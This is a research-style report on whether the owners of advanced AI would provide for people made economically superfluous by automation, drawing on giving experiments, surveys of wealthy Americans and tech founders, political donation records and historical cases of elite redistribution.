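# Would the Owners of AI Share? Evidence from the Values, Giving and Politics of the Very Rich

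## What is being asked, and what could count as evidence

Most adults live on what they earn by working. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, income will go mainly to whoever owns the machines, and people without savings will need some kind of transfer. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts proposals for such transfers by how much control they give ordinary people over the capital that produces the income. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, gives them a little control, and personal holdings of company shares give them more. Philanthropy, in which people receive whatever the owners choose to give, is at the "no control" end of the scale.

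AI owners are the people who own or control the companies and computing capital behind advanced AI. This report asks whether they would still choose to provide for everyone else if they no longer needed anyone else's labour, military service, votes or goodwill. They could provide by giving, or by tolerating redistribution, the movement of income or wealth from richer to poorer people through taxes and public programmes. Even a basic income would depend on their choice if they were powerful enough to repeal it.

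Nobody has yet been in that position, so the nearest evidence comes from today's very rich (roughly the top 1% by wealth) and from the elites of earlier societies.

### One gift, six motives

Suppose the owner of a building firm pays for a playground at the village school. She may want the children to have somewhere safe to play, and would have paid even if nobody found out. This is internalized concern, which means caring about other people's welfare for its own sake. She may enjoy being a person who gives, a satisfaction economists call warm glow. Her firm's name is on the gate, which is good for her reputation, and the gift lowers her tax bill. Teenagers broke into her yard last summer, and she is afraid they will come back unless they have somewhere else to go. The school will soon choose a builder for its new classrooms, so she may also expect the contract in exchange.

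The playground is the same whatever her motives, and she may not know which weighed most. Researchers have found all of these motives and more. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, which developed the economics of warm glow, Andreoni (1990) also listed social pressure, guilt and sympathy. In *A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy*, Bekkers and Wiepking (2011) reviewed more than 500 articles and identified eight forces behind giving, including altruism, reputation, and costs and benefits.

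People who give for different reasons act differently when circumstances change. If the village council pays for the playground first, an owner who cares about the children is pleased and keeps her money, while an owner who wanted the glow of giving has lost her chance. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, tested this with an experiment. They paired each participant with a real child whose home had been through a fire, and let the participant pay for books that the Red Cross would give to that child. Then they took money from the participant and put the same amount towards the books. Someone who cares only whether the child gets books should cut their own gift by exactly the amount taken, a response called complete crowd-out, while someone who gives for the glow should cut it by much less.

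Crowd-out was 97% when the experimenters contributed little and fell to 82% when they contributed a lot, as we would expect if people have both motives and the child's need is already largely met. In the statistical model that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted to the results, warm glow had less than a twentieth of the weight of altruism on average, and only 9% of participants gave purely for warm glow. So internalized concern exists and can be the dominant motive in the right setting. But this setting favored it, with a single child, an obvious need and a small sum, and the participants were not millionaires.

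Warm glow needs no audience and could survive the loss of every outside pressure. But the act of giving is enough to satisfy it, so a donor can get the glow from a gift that leaves most of the need unmet.

### The pressures that now make the rich share

A constraint is any outside pressure that rewards generosity or punishes selfishness. The very rich face many constraints. They need workers, customers, and police and soldiers to guard their property. They are subject to laws, taxes, elections and, ultimately, the possibility of revolt. They also have reputations to lose.

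*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their own institutions without a sudden seizure of power by AI, discusses each item on this list that concerns the state. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave them reasons to fund schools and widen political rights. Even collecting taxes depends on most people complying without being forced. A dictatorship still has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* makes the parallel point about markets, which reward investment in people because people are both the producers and buyers.

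Full automation could weaken each of these ties. Strikes have no force if machines do the work. Owners who trade mainly with one another do not need many customers. Autonomous weapons might not refuse orders, and AI surveillance might break up protests before they form. The worry is that most people could become economically superfluous, meaning that the powerful no longer need their work, military service or purchases.

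The usual analogy is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar revenue. Such a government hardly needs taxes, so it can ignore its citizens while spending enough on the army and leading families to keep them loyal. The analogy is useful but not decisive. Norway spends its large oil income on public services, and it was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that much depends on the institutions in place when the new income arrives.

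Law, taxation and elections are therefore harder to predict. Automation does not abolish them, but it may weaken the forces that sustain them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which people still vote but their votes decide less and less. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* agrees that cheap AI labour removes a major force pushing countries to serve their citizens, but expects existing democracies to last for at least a while.

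Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Practically every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Each rich taxpayer keeps paying because the others' taxes fund a legal system that punishes anyone who stops, and this arrangement need not end. This is a fair objection to the idea that people only provide for those who are useful to them, but it is not conclusive, since pensioners vote and most of the workers who support them expect to be old one day.

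Some pressures on AI owners could outlast automation. An owner would still have friends, rivals, a spouse and children, and would presumably still care what they thought. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of the robots value one another's cooperation and happen to make it conditional on a yearly transfer to everyone else. They add that a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could upset the bargain, and that to their knowledge nobody proposes relying on it. Wanting the esteem of peers would encourage sharing only if those peers admired sharing, and a circle of owners could as easily admire whoever builds the most. Conscience would also remain, but it is internalized concern rather than a constraint.

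### Ranking the evidence

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what people choose when they have to give something up. Survey answers are stated preferences and are the weakest evidence here, because people can say they favour helping the poor without giving anything up. Surveys are still useful, particularly when rich people admit to something unflattering or openly oppose a policy.

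Experiments with real money come next. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum with another, who has no say. In an ultimatum game, the other person can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. If someone offers more in the ultimatum game, the difference roughly measures how much of that offer was caution. This report has to make the same distinction between generosity and caution when it asks whether the owners of AI would share. In a spectator experiment, a person with nothing at stake divides real money between two others, so self-interest doesn't affect the choice.

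Experiments can separate people's motives, but they are poor at forecasting what a particular person will do with a fortune. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, had about 9,000 Danes make anonymous choices, such as whether to take 188 kroner each with a stranger or keep 212 and leave the stranger 112. They then looked up the same people's donations in tax records. Those who most disliked being ahead were 8 percentage points more likely to give to humanitarian aid than those who minded least, after controls for income, wealth, education and much else. That is a meaningful difference in a population where 21% gave to any charity, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Other studies have found weaker links. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*,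 cite an earlier review in which the average correlation between behaviour in such games and behaviour outside them was 0.14. In their own experiments, the dictator game predicted gifts to a street collector much better once the recipient was in real need, the player had earned the money and the two sides met face to face, but it still did not predict interest in volunteering.

Records of giving rank higher because the sums are large and the choices are real. However, they don't separate the possible motives behind a gift like the playground, and the absence of a gift is ambiguous too. An experiment described in a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago suggests that a millionaire who calls for higher taxes on millionaires but never gives the treasury extra money need not be a hypocrite. The 1,600 participants played "rich" members, with 350 cents each,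 in groups where half the members were poor and had 10 cents each. They were more willing to vote for a transfer from all the rich to all the poor than to make a gift on their own for the poor to share. In groups of 200 they gave alone less often than in groups of four, but their votes did not change. Someone who cares about the result can sensibly refuse to give alone and still vote for the tax, because one person's gift makes little difference to a large group and a tax on all the rich makes a larger one.

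The same experiment suggests that it also matters whom the giver cares about, which totals of giving hide. Participants gave more readily to a single poor player described as a "matched partner" than to one described as a "randomly selected person", though the gift worked in the same way. If a change of two words can affect giving that much, whom people care about matters as much as how strongly they care. A billionaire might care deeply about an old university, an opera house and medical research, and give them nine-tenths of a fortune, without providing anything for a displaced clerk in Manila. Evidence that AI owners care a lot is therefore only weak evidence that they care widely, and vice versa.

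Political spending is even stronger evidence, because it is often an attempt to change the constraint itself. A rich person who funds both a food bank and a campaign against a wealth tax has shown a willingness to give and a wish to keep the decision in private hands. But people may oppose a tax because they think the government would waste the money, and may support one for reasons other than kindness. Epper and colleagues found that people who most disliked having less than others were about 10 percentage points more likely to support redistribution but 5.5 points less likely to donate.

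Historical cases in which a constraint changed come closest to the question, which is how the same sort of people would act with a pressure removed. If provision collapses when the pressure goes, the pressure was sustaining it. If provision continues and no new pressure has replaced the old one, internalized concern becomes the better explanation.

Norway after the Russian Revolution is a revealing example. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* documents it from party and parliamentary archives. Attempts to pass an eight-hour working day had failed in 1909 and 1915. In 1919 the Norwegian Labour Party joined the Comintern, the international organisation of revolutionary parties run from Moscow, and parliament passed the law that year. Employers and politicians who had fought such reforms now supported them and explained why. The Conservative Fredrik Stang said of a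 change to the voting system, "The choice is between electoral reform or revolution and civil war". When the threat of revolution subsided around 1923, politicians dropped the proposals they had not yet enacted.

These were largely the same people a few years apart, so a slow change in moral outlook is a poor explanation. The end of the First World War changed much else at the same time, but Rasmussen and Knutsen also compared countries. After allowing for war experience, growth and the strength of social democratic parties, they found that countries under greater revolutionary threat cut working hours by more. Countries that had faced more threat in 1919 still had shorter hours at the end of the Cold War. Rasmussen and Knutsen attribute this mainly to the communist parties founded in those years, which kept up the pressure.

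*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses a model to explain why a frightened elite would give up power when it could simply pay the poor. In the model, a rich elite rules a poor majority, which has a probability *q* of being able to revolt in any period. The elite cares only about its own income, so it sets the tax rate at zero whenever the poor cannot revolt. When they can, the elite can either hand over transfers and stay in charge, or give the poor the vote, after which the poor set the tax.

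- If *q* is above a certain threshold, transfers are enough. The poor will soon be dangerous again, so they can count on being paid again.
- If *q* is below the threshold, the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger passes. They would sooner revolt than accept, and only the vote will prevent it.

A selfish elite's promise is thus worth least where threats are rare. If automation pushed *q* to zero, an elite in this model that still held power would never redistribute or share power. A country that was already democratic would go on redistributing, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, and automation might make that assumption false. The model assumes that elites are selfish, so it can't show that real ones are. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast their account with what they call the Enlightenment view, that elites widened the vote because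 their values had changed. They accept that changed values played some part, especially in votes for women, but judge that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to the poor mainly out of fear.

### Three hazards

Very rich people are few and hard to reach, and they rarely answer surveys. Those who do may be unusually public-spirited, or unusually keen to seem so. Non-response is a problem even in the general population. Of the Danes whom Epper and colleagues invited, 23% took part, and they were somewhat richer and better educated than the rest. Reweighting the sample for income and schooling did not change the study's conclusions, but it could not correct for differences in generosity, because no register records them.

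People who become rich are also not a random sample of the population. *The Wealth Gap in Fairness Preferences*, a study of the wealthiest 5% of Americans, found that those who had become wealthy themselves accepted more inequality than the public did, while those born into wealth had views close to everyone else's. A difference in views between rich and poor may therefore reflect who gets rich, or how getting rich changes them, rather than the effect of having money. Most of the large AI fortunes are new, so evidence about heirs may be a poor guide to the views of AI owners.

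The last hazard is that no past elite had AI, and no statistical method can correct for that. Every earlier ruling class needed other people, if only soldiers to keep the rest down, so history can show what happened when one constraint weakened but not what happens when nearly all of them disappear at once. The difference could also favour the poor. No past elite was as rich as AI owners might become, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* argues that 1% of future wealth or far less would be enough to keep everyone comfortable, and that many of the people now getting rich from AI have shown an interest in giving. Feeding a whole county would have ruined a medieval lord, but an AI owner might barely notice the cost, so historical records of costly generosity could understate what such a person would do.

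## What millionaires and technology founders say they want from government

An ordinary poll of 1,500 Americans reaches about 15 people from the top 1% of earners, and the pollster usually can't tell which ones they are, because they share the questionnaire's top income bracket with people who are comfortable but not rich. Researchers who want to know what the very rich think have to seek them out specifically. Two careful surveys that did so got very different results. Few rich households around Chicago wanted the government to provide a decent living for people without work, whereas most technology founders wanted to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes.

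### Rich households around Chicago

In 2011 the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright ran a pilot survey of the wealthiest 1% in the Chicago area, reported in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, did the fieldwork. Private researchers cannot get the most reliable lists of rich Americans, which come from tax returns, so NORC's statisticians started with a commercial list of roughly the wealthiest 4% of households and added a list of business executives. They used details such as home values and business size to pick out those likely to be in the top 1%, then drew names at random from the city and its affluent suburbs.

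In *Political Participation by Wealthy Americans*, Cook, Page and Moskowitz (2013) describe how the team tried to avoid interviewing mainly people who were keen on politics. The invitations emphasised how people had achieved economic success and what they gave to charity, and the interviewers left politics until later. Of the eligible people in the sample, 37% gave an interview, compared with 22% in the telephone poll that Cook and colleagues used to represent the general public.

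NORC interviewed 104 people. The first 21 came from a cruder selection method that let in many households below the top 1%, so the team reported results for the other 83. Their median wealth was $7.5 million, and a few much larger fortunes, none close to a billion dollars, pulled the mean up to about $14 million.

Page and colleagues compared their answers with those of the general public.

| The government should... | Wealthy | General public |
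|---|---|---|
| see that no one is without food, clothing or shelter | 43% | 68% |
| set a minimum wage that keeps a full-time worker's family out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed | 23% | 50% |
| provide jobs for people who cannot find private work | 8% | 53% |
| redistribute wealth by heavy taxes on the rich | 17% | 52% |

With only 83 respondents, chance could move the figures for the wealthy by up to about ten percentage points, but it could not easily produce gaps of 25 to 45 points.

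The rich and the public both favoured spending on infrastructure and early education, and most of the rich rejected a minimal state that provides only defence and police. But roads and schools also benefit employers, who need to transport goods and hire people who can read. Some respondents may have supported education to give every child a fair start, and others to get a better workforce. The second reason would no longer apply to an owner who didn't employ anyone.

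Two of the policies in the table would not help in a fully automated economy. A minimum wage does nothing for people without a wage, and a public job would be make-work if machines did everything better. That leaves the guarantee of food, clothing and shelter, and the decent standard of living for the unemployed. Fewer than one in four of the rich supported the decent standard of living. Nearly twice as many supported the guarantee of necessities, but that was still less than half. If these views carried over unchanged and the rich had the final say, people without work could not count on a public guarantee of the basics.

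These views would probably change somewhat if AI replaced human workers. In 2011 an unemployed person might find a job, and a rich respondent could reasonably worry that generous benefits would discourage them from looking. That worry would disappear if there were no jobs to look for. Cost also mattered. The survey took place soon after a financial crisis, and Page and colleagues found that the wealthy named budget deficits as the country's most important problem more often than any other. An economy made much richer by AI could more easily afford a decent living for everyone.

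On the other hand, the respondents gave these answers when the unemployed could still vote and most of them would soon be useful to employers again. Neither kind of leverage was under threat, so we can't tell from the answers how much of the remaining support depended on that leverage.

Cook and colleagues found that 60% of the respondents had recently given money to a political cause, compared with 18% of the public, and that about half had contacted a federal official or the official's staff in the past six months. When interviewers asked about the most important of these contacts, 44% of the classifiable answers concerned the respondent's own narrow economic interest. One respondent, for example, had wanted the Treasury to honour a promise of bailout money to a Chicago bank. The other 56% concerned wider matters, such as health care or the deficit. Cook and colleagues suspect that the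 self-interested share was higher, since respondents could choose which contact to talk about. The wider matters also included complaints about too much government spending, so these contacts were not necessarily generous.

### Founders who would tax but not regulate

AI owners probably have more in common with technology founders than with a cross-section of rich Chicago households. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) approached a random sample of 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry, in February 2017, and 691 (16%) replied. The respondents' companies had raised more than $19.6 billion in total. Most respondents were millionaires, which at the time put a person in about the top 4% of American adults, so many were less rich than the Chicago households.

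In the same week, Broockman and colleagues surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties, most of them millionaires too, and 1,636 members of the public. About 70 of the public respondents said they were millionaires. This group is small and may not have been telling the truth, but its answers give a rough idea of what other well-off Americans thought.

The founders were liberal about taxes and spending. 83% supported higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year, 76% supported them on people making over $250,000, and 82% wanted universal health care even if taxes had to rise to pay for it. Three-quarters supported federal programmes that benefit only the poor, and just 6% wanted to cut spending on the poor. Broockman and colleagues also asked the Chicago survey's question about a minimal state. Only 24% of founders liked the idea, compared with 68% of Republican donors and 44% of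 Democrats in the general public.

Many founders cared about people outside the United States. About 44% said that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans, a larger share than in any other group, and 56% wanted more immigration. This is modest evidence that founders might share AI's gains with people in other countries, such as a clerk in Manila who loses her job to AI.

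The founders' views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. Most (82%) thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Some 70% thought the government should not regulate Uber as strictly as taxis.

To check that the same people really held both sets of views, Broockman and colleagues asked everyone to choose among four combinations.

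| Closest to own view | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, and regulate business tightly | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, but do not regulate tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly, but do not tax the wealthy for social programmes | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
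| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

An option that would tax the wealthy to fund social programmes was chosen by 78% of founders, compared with 62% of millionaires in the general public. In an interview for *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra described the founders' approach as letting markets operate and then redistributing income.

This combination is almost ideal for people without work. They have no use for rules about dismissal, and taxes on the wealthy could pay for everything they need. The difficulty is keeping those taxes in place. Unions have campaigned for social programmes as well as wages, so a founder who wants to tax the rich but weaken unions would be weakening one of the groups that would resist if the rich changed their minds.

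### Interests or values?

Broockman and colleagues explain these views by predispositions, broad attitudes that people form early and mostly keep. An industry attracts people with certain predispositions, and working in it may strengthen those attitudes. The founders scored low on authoritarianism, which fits their liberal views on social questions, and high on cosmopolitanism, which fits their interest in people abroad. They also viewed markets and entrepreneurs very favourably, which could explain their dislike of regulation.

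The researchers tested another explanation, that founders dislike regulation because it costs them money. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise its prices when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to do so on a holiday. If the founders were only defending their industry, they should have been less likely to call the florists' pricing fair. But 93% of founders thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

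In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording of a statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. Founders agreed more when the statement named the technology industry and less when it named banks. But Democratic donors, most of whom had no stake in technology, shifted in the same directions, so the founders' shift is weak evidence that they were favoring their own industry. Founders also wanted to reduce the influence of public-sector unions about as much as that of private-sector unions, even though public-sector unions don't bargain with technology companies.

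Finally, Broockman and colleagues surveyed Stanford undergraduates, since Stanford has produced more founders than any other American university. Among computer science students, 57% favored taxing the wealthy without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. Most of these students had not yet started a company, so the pattern seems to appear before founders get rich. Broockman and colleagues note that students protecting businesses they hoped to own would be expected to oppose taxing the wealthy as well.

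All of this is good evidence that founders' views on regulation are partly sincere. It is much weaker evidence about why they support redistribution, which matters most to people without work, because none of the experiments tested that. Broockman and colleagues mainly suggest that Americans judge welfare programmes partly by how they feel about the racial minorities they imagine receiving the money, and that founders score low on racial resentment. If so, founders' support does not come from self-interest, but it could still depend on whom they picture as the recipients.

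The paper also mentions that the motive may be more self-interested, since a stronger safety net might give the technology industry a healthier and more skilled population to hire from. Full automation would remove that motive.

### After 2017

In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), Malhotra asked what founders would do about their disagreement with the Democrats over regulation. He borrowed two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Unhappy members of an organisation can use "voice", arguing for change from inside, or "exit", leaving.

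In July 2024 the technology founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of the best-known venture capital firms, endorsed Donald Trump for president. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), Andreessen argued that an anti-capitalist wing of the Democratic Party threatened to tax start-ups and their investors out of existence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that Horowitz objected to the Democrats' proposal to tax unrealised capital gains. If a founder's shares rise from $10 million to $1 billion, the gain is unrealised until she sells them, and under ordinary American income tax rules she owes nothing on it before then.

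This may explain why an industry that told pollsters it wanted higher taxes on the rich reacted so angrily to a proposal for one. Two of the tax questions in 2017 were about people making over $250,000 or $1 million a year. A founder whose wealth consists of unsold shares can have a modest income, so she could support both taxes and pay little more herself. The 2024 proposal would have taxed the gains on those shares. Opponents also argued that founders would have to find cash to pay tax on gains that existed only on paper, which is a real difficulty.

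Political money from the very rich shifted toward Republicans in 2024. Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics* reports that Elon Musk spent $294 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans that year, and that the party had courted technology leaders by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis by the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, which found that the 100 billionaire families who gave the most sent 70% of their political money that year to committees backing Republicans. Musk said in 2025 that he would cut back on political giving, but he was giving again in the 2026 campaign. Some technology billionaires also spent heavily during that campaign against a California tax on their wealth.

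The typical founder did not necessarily change sides. During the 2024 campaign, Anna Massoglia of OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, told CBS News that she saw a conservative faction becoming more active rather than the big technology companies switching parties. More than 800 venture capitalists signed a pledge to support Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, according to VCs for Kamala (2024), the group that organised it. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that almost seven in ten voters in Silicon Valley voted against Trump. Most people who live there are not founders, however.

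Broockman and colleagues have not published a repeat of their survey, so nobody knows how far ordinary founders' opinions have moved. The richest few may have changed their minds, or they may never have agreed with the rest. Donations are probably a better guide than the survey to what AI owners will do. The survey counts every founder equally, but Musk's $294 million in donations bought him more influence than thousands of ordinary founders have, and ownership of advanced AI is similarly concentrated.

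The donations also show priorities that a survey can miss. In the 2017 survey, a founder could support both higher taxes and lighter regulation, but in an election she usually had to choose between a party that offered one and a party that offered the other. Many of the largest donors chose the party that offered lighter regulation and lower taxes. This fits the survey's findings on regulation and suggests that any support these donors had for redistribution was weaker than their preference for lighter regulation.

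### Silent billionaires and outspoken millionaires

Billionaires rarely answer surveys, so for *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe searched the web for everything the 100 richest American billionaires had said in public about taxes, social spending and other policies. They then compared the statements with records of political donations and other activity.

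Page and colleagues found that, over about ten years, 97 of the 100 had said nothing publicly about Social Security, the public pension on which most older Americans rely. These people could have got into a newspaper whenever they liked. A number of those who said nothing gave large sums to candidates and committees that wanted to cut taxes on the wealthy, abolish the estate tax or move Social Security into private accounts. Page and colleagues call this "stealth politics".

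A donation is an imperfect guide to a donor's views on any one policy, because someone who gives to a Republican may care mainly about trade or abortion. But the study is a useful warning against treating the few billionaires who speak up as typical. Warren Buffett, the investor, who has argued for years that people like him should pay more tax, is one of the few whose opinion on the subject is well known. The silence of the others also suggests that concern for their reputation still restrains the very rich a little, since they would have less reason to keep quiet if they thought the public would admire their views on pensions and taxes. But in these cases that concern affected what they said in public much more than where they sent their money.

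Millionaires who want higher taxes have been much more vocal. Most of the polls that reporters cite come from Patriotic Millionaires, a group of rich people who campaign for higher taxes on the rich. Survation interviewed 3,900 people online for the most recent one, *Survey of G20 Millionaires* (2026), which the group commissioned. The group's press release, *Nearly 80 percent of millionaires think super rich buy political influence* (2026), defines a millionaire as someone with more than $1 million in assets, not counting their home. Some 65% of those polled favoured higher taxes on very wealthy people, and 63% supported a 2% annual tax on the wealth of multimillionaires and billionaires. Fewer, 57%, supported a higher tax on their own investable assets, and 24% opposed it.

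In an earlier American poll for the same group, YouGov surveyed 800 millionaires online in May and June 2024 (Patriotic Millionaires 2024). About six in ten supported a tax rate of at least 50% on income above $100 million a year. *Money* remarked that most millionaires support higher taxes as long as someone richer pays them. Survation's result for people's own assets shows that this is too harsh, but answers to another of its questions partly support it. When asked how much wealth is too much, only 13% of millionaires named a figure of $10 million or less, while two-thirds named $100 million or more or said that no amount was extreme.

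The exact percentages also deserve little weight. The respondents came from online panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys, and people with a hundred million dollars probably seldom volunteer. Survation did not weight the answers to match the population of millionaires. The survey asked at length about the harm that extreme wealth does to democracy and the media before it asked about tax. The question about respondents' own assets told them to assume that the money would go to better public services, help with the cost of living and a more stable economy, an assurance most taxpayers don't get.

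Support may also be falling. In a similar poll that Survation ran for the group in December 2023, 74% supported higher taxes on wealth and 75% supported a 2% tax on billionaires (Fortune, 2024). Two-thirds of the same respondents said they would accept higher taxes on themselves to improve public services, according to Mother Jones' *Global Millionaires Say Yes to Taxing Extreme Wealth, Poll Finds* (2024). The 2026 figures are about ten points lower on all three questions, though changes in wording or in the panel could account for part of the drop.

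In Survation's poll, 65% of millionaires favoured taxing the very wealthy, but only 17% of the Chicago respondents wanted the government to redistribute wealth by heavy taxes on the rich. Some of the difference is due to who answered, since a retired dentist with $1.2 million in savings would qualify for Survation's poll but would have been far too poor for the Chicago one. Some is due to the wording of the questions. "Heavy taxes" sounds like a punishment, and people of all incomes tend to like particular taxes and programmes better than redistribution in the abstract. Survation also reminded respondents that the people paying the tax would still be very wealthy afterwards. The polls show that many moderately rich people can accept a higher tax when they know what it is for, but they provide very little evidence about people with enough money to own an AI company.

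### Does opposing a programme mean not caring?

Of the Chicago respondents, 57% did not agree that the government should make sure everyone has food, clothing and shelter. The question combined a goal with a method, and a respondent could have shared the goal but preferred to leave the job to charities, churches or the states. The figure therefore doesn't show how many respondents cared whether people went hungry.

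People can doubt the government's competence and still support spending on the poor. The founders were more likely to disagree than to agree that the government does a good job of running programmes for the poor, and they preferred to have private organisations run them, but three-quarters still wanted the programmes. The Chicago respondents trusted the government with infrastructure and early education, so they can't have thought it incompetent at everything.

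They must have objected to something more specific, and their reason matters a great deal to people who might depend on AI owners' decisions for a living. If the rich were worried that benefits discourage work, automation would remove the objection. If they believed that people deserve what they earn in the market, the objection could survive automation and even grow stronger, because the owners would feel they had earned the machines' output too. Researchers have tested for this belief by asking rich people to divide strangers' earnings. If some of the rich simply did not care about the poor, they currently help to feed them only because the law makes them pay taxes.

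Neither Page and colleagues nor Broockman and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a country with no jobs to find. That question would separate the people who worry about work incentives from the rest, and it would be easy to add to the next survey. The answers still wouldn't commit respondents to anything. But when a rich person says that private charity should look after the poor, researchers can compare that view with tax records and foundation accounts, which show what the rich give and to whom.

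## How the rich divide other people's earnings in experiments

A rich person who opposes a tax on the rich may think the people paying it deserve to keep their money, or she may just want to keep her own. Spectator experiments can separate these motives because the person dividing the money has no stake in it.

Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023), in *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, ran such an experiment with 465 Americans from the top 5% by income or wealth and 417 from the general population. The researchers hired pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker got $1 for taking part and spent five minutes checking a list of identification numbers for errors, a job tedious enough that effort would matter more than talent. One worker in each pair would also get a $6 bonus and the other none, unless one of these Americans, called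 the spectator, changed the split. The spectator learned why that worker had got the bonus and could move any whole number of dollars between the two. The researchers then paid the workers accordingly.

Cohn and colleagues varied how the bonus was awarded. In the luck version, a random draw decided who got it. In the merit version, it went to the worker who had corrected more errors. The mixed version also rewarded performance, but a worker's score had a 20% chance of dropping to zero. Each spectator saw only one version.

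Nobody could reward or punish the spectators for what they chose, so their choices should be close to their own ideas of fairness. But the money belonged to other people, so dividing it fairly cost the spectators nothing.

### Scoring a choice

Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran a similar experiment with business students and scored each choice by how unequal it left the two workers. If the workers end up with *a* and *b* dollars, the score is:

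inequality = |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

The numerator is the gap between the two workers' earnings, and the denominator is their total earnings. A spectator who leaves the bonus alone, at $6 and $0, scores 6/6 = 1, the maximum. Moving $1 leaves $5 and $1, which scores 4/6, or 0.67. Moving $2 gives a score of 0.33, and an equal split scores 0.

Redistribution can also shrink the total. Suppose the loser receives only 50 cents of each dollar the spectator takes from the winner. Taking $2 now leaves the winner with $4 and the loser with $1, a score of 3/5 = 0.6. To give both workers the same amount, the spectator has to take $4, which leaves each with $2 and reduces the total by a third.

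### America's top 5%

Cohn and colleagues counted people as top 5% if their household income was above $250,000 or they had at least $1 million in financial assets. The actual top 5% cut-off for wealth was about $1.7 million, so some of the group were a little below the top 5%. The figures in this table come from the team's earlier draft, *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (2019), with the average shares converted into inequality scores.

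| Reason for the bonus | Share moved by top 5% | Share moved by other 95% | Inequality left by top 5% | Inequality left by other 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 36.5% | 42.6% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | 27.4% | 32.9% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Merit | 23.8% | 26.3% | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The rich left more inequality than everyone else in every version, though the difference in the merit version could be due to chance. Both groups moved much more money when the bonus came from luck, with 70% of the rich and 80% of everyone else fully equalizing the workers' earnings. Most rich Americans evidently don't think that winning a draw entitles someone to the whole prize.

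Researchers use these choices to estimate how common three ideas of fairness are. Egalitarians split the money equally even when one worker did better. Meritocrats even out differences due to luck but let the better worker keep more. Libertarians, in the sense used here, leave the bonus with the winner even after a random draw. About 60% of both the rich and the rest were meritocrats, although Cohn and colleagues had expected that the rich might be unusually devoted to merit. The rich were more likely to be libertarians (25% versus 12%) and less likely to be egalitarians (9% versus 18%).

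Some obvious explanations did not account for the rich group's views on tax. The rich and the rest rated the importance of hard work over luck almost identically, and they trusted the federal government equally little. The rich also said they were slightly more willing to give to good causes, and reported donating 6.5% of their income, compared with 4.3% for everyone else. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that someone can accept a wide gap between two strangers' earnings and still give to charity.

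Rich people who had risen from a poorer childhood, or whose money came mainly from a business or investments, moved much less money to the losing worker than other rich people did. Those who grew up rich chose much as the general public did. Differences in social mobility accounted for between 32% and 39% of the gap between the rich and the general public, while age, sex and education accounted for none of it. Business owners tolerated the most inequality. They left an average inequality of 0.35 in the luck version, according to a reanalysis of the data by Preuss and colleagues, which is roughly $4 for the winner and $2 for the loser.

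The people who had become rich after being poorer, who most resemble AI owners, were more tolerant of inequality, though one might hope that remembering being poorer would make them less so. The study can't show whether getting rich made them more tolerant.

People's ideas of fairness in the experiment were related to their views on tax and how they voted. On average the top 5% wanted to cut the top rate of income tax, while the rest wanted to leave it about where it was. Among those who voted in 2016, 47% of the rich and 37% of the rest chose Donald Trump, who had promised tax cuts. University of Michigan's *What the wealthy consider 'fair' may not be equal to others* (2023) reports that fairness preferences statistically explain up to a third of the gap in tax views and 45% of the gap in voting. That is, the gaps shrink by that much when the researchers compare rich and non-rich people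 who divided the workers' money in similar ways. Differences in self-reported altruism explained none of the gap in tax views, but the rich were also more likely to have to pay the taxes in question, which could account for some of what is left. The voting figure is harder to interpret because people voted for Trump for many reasons besides tax.

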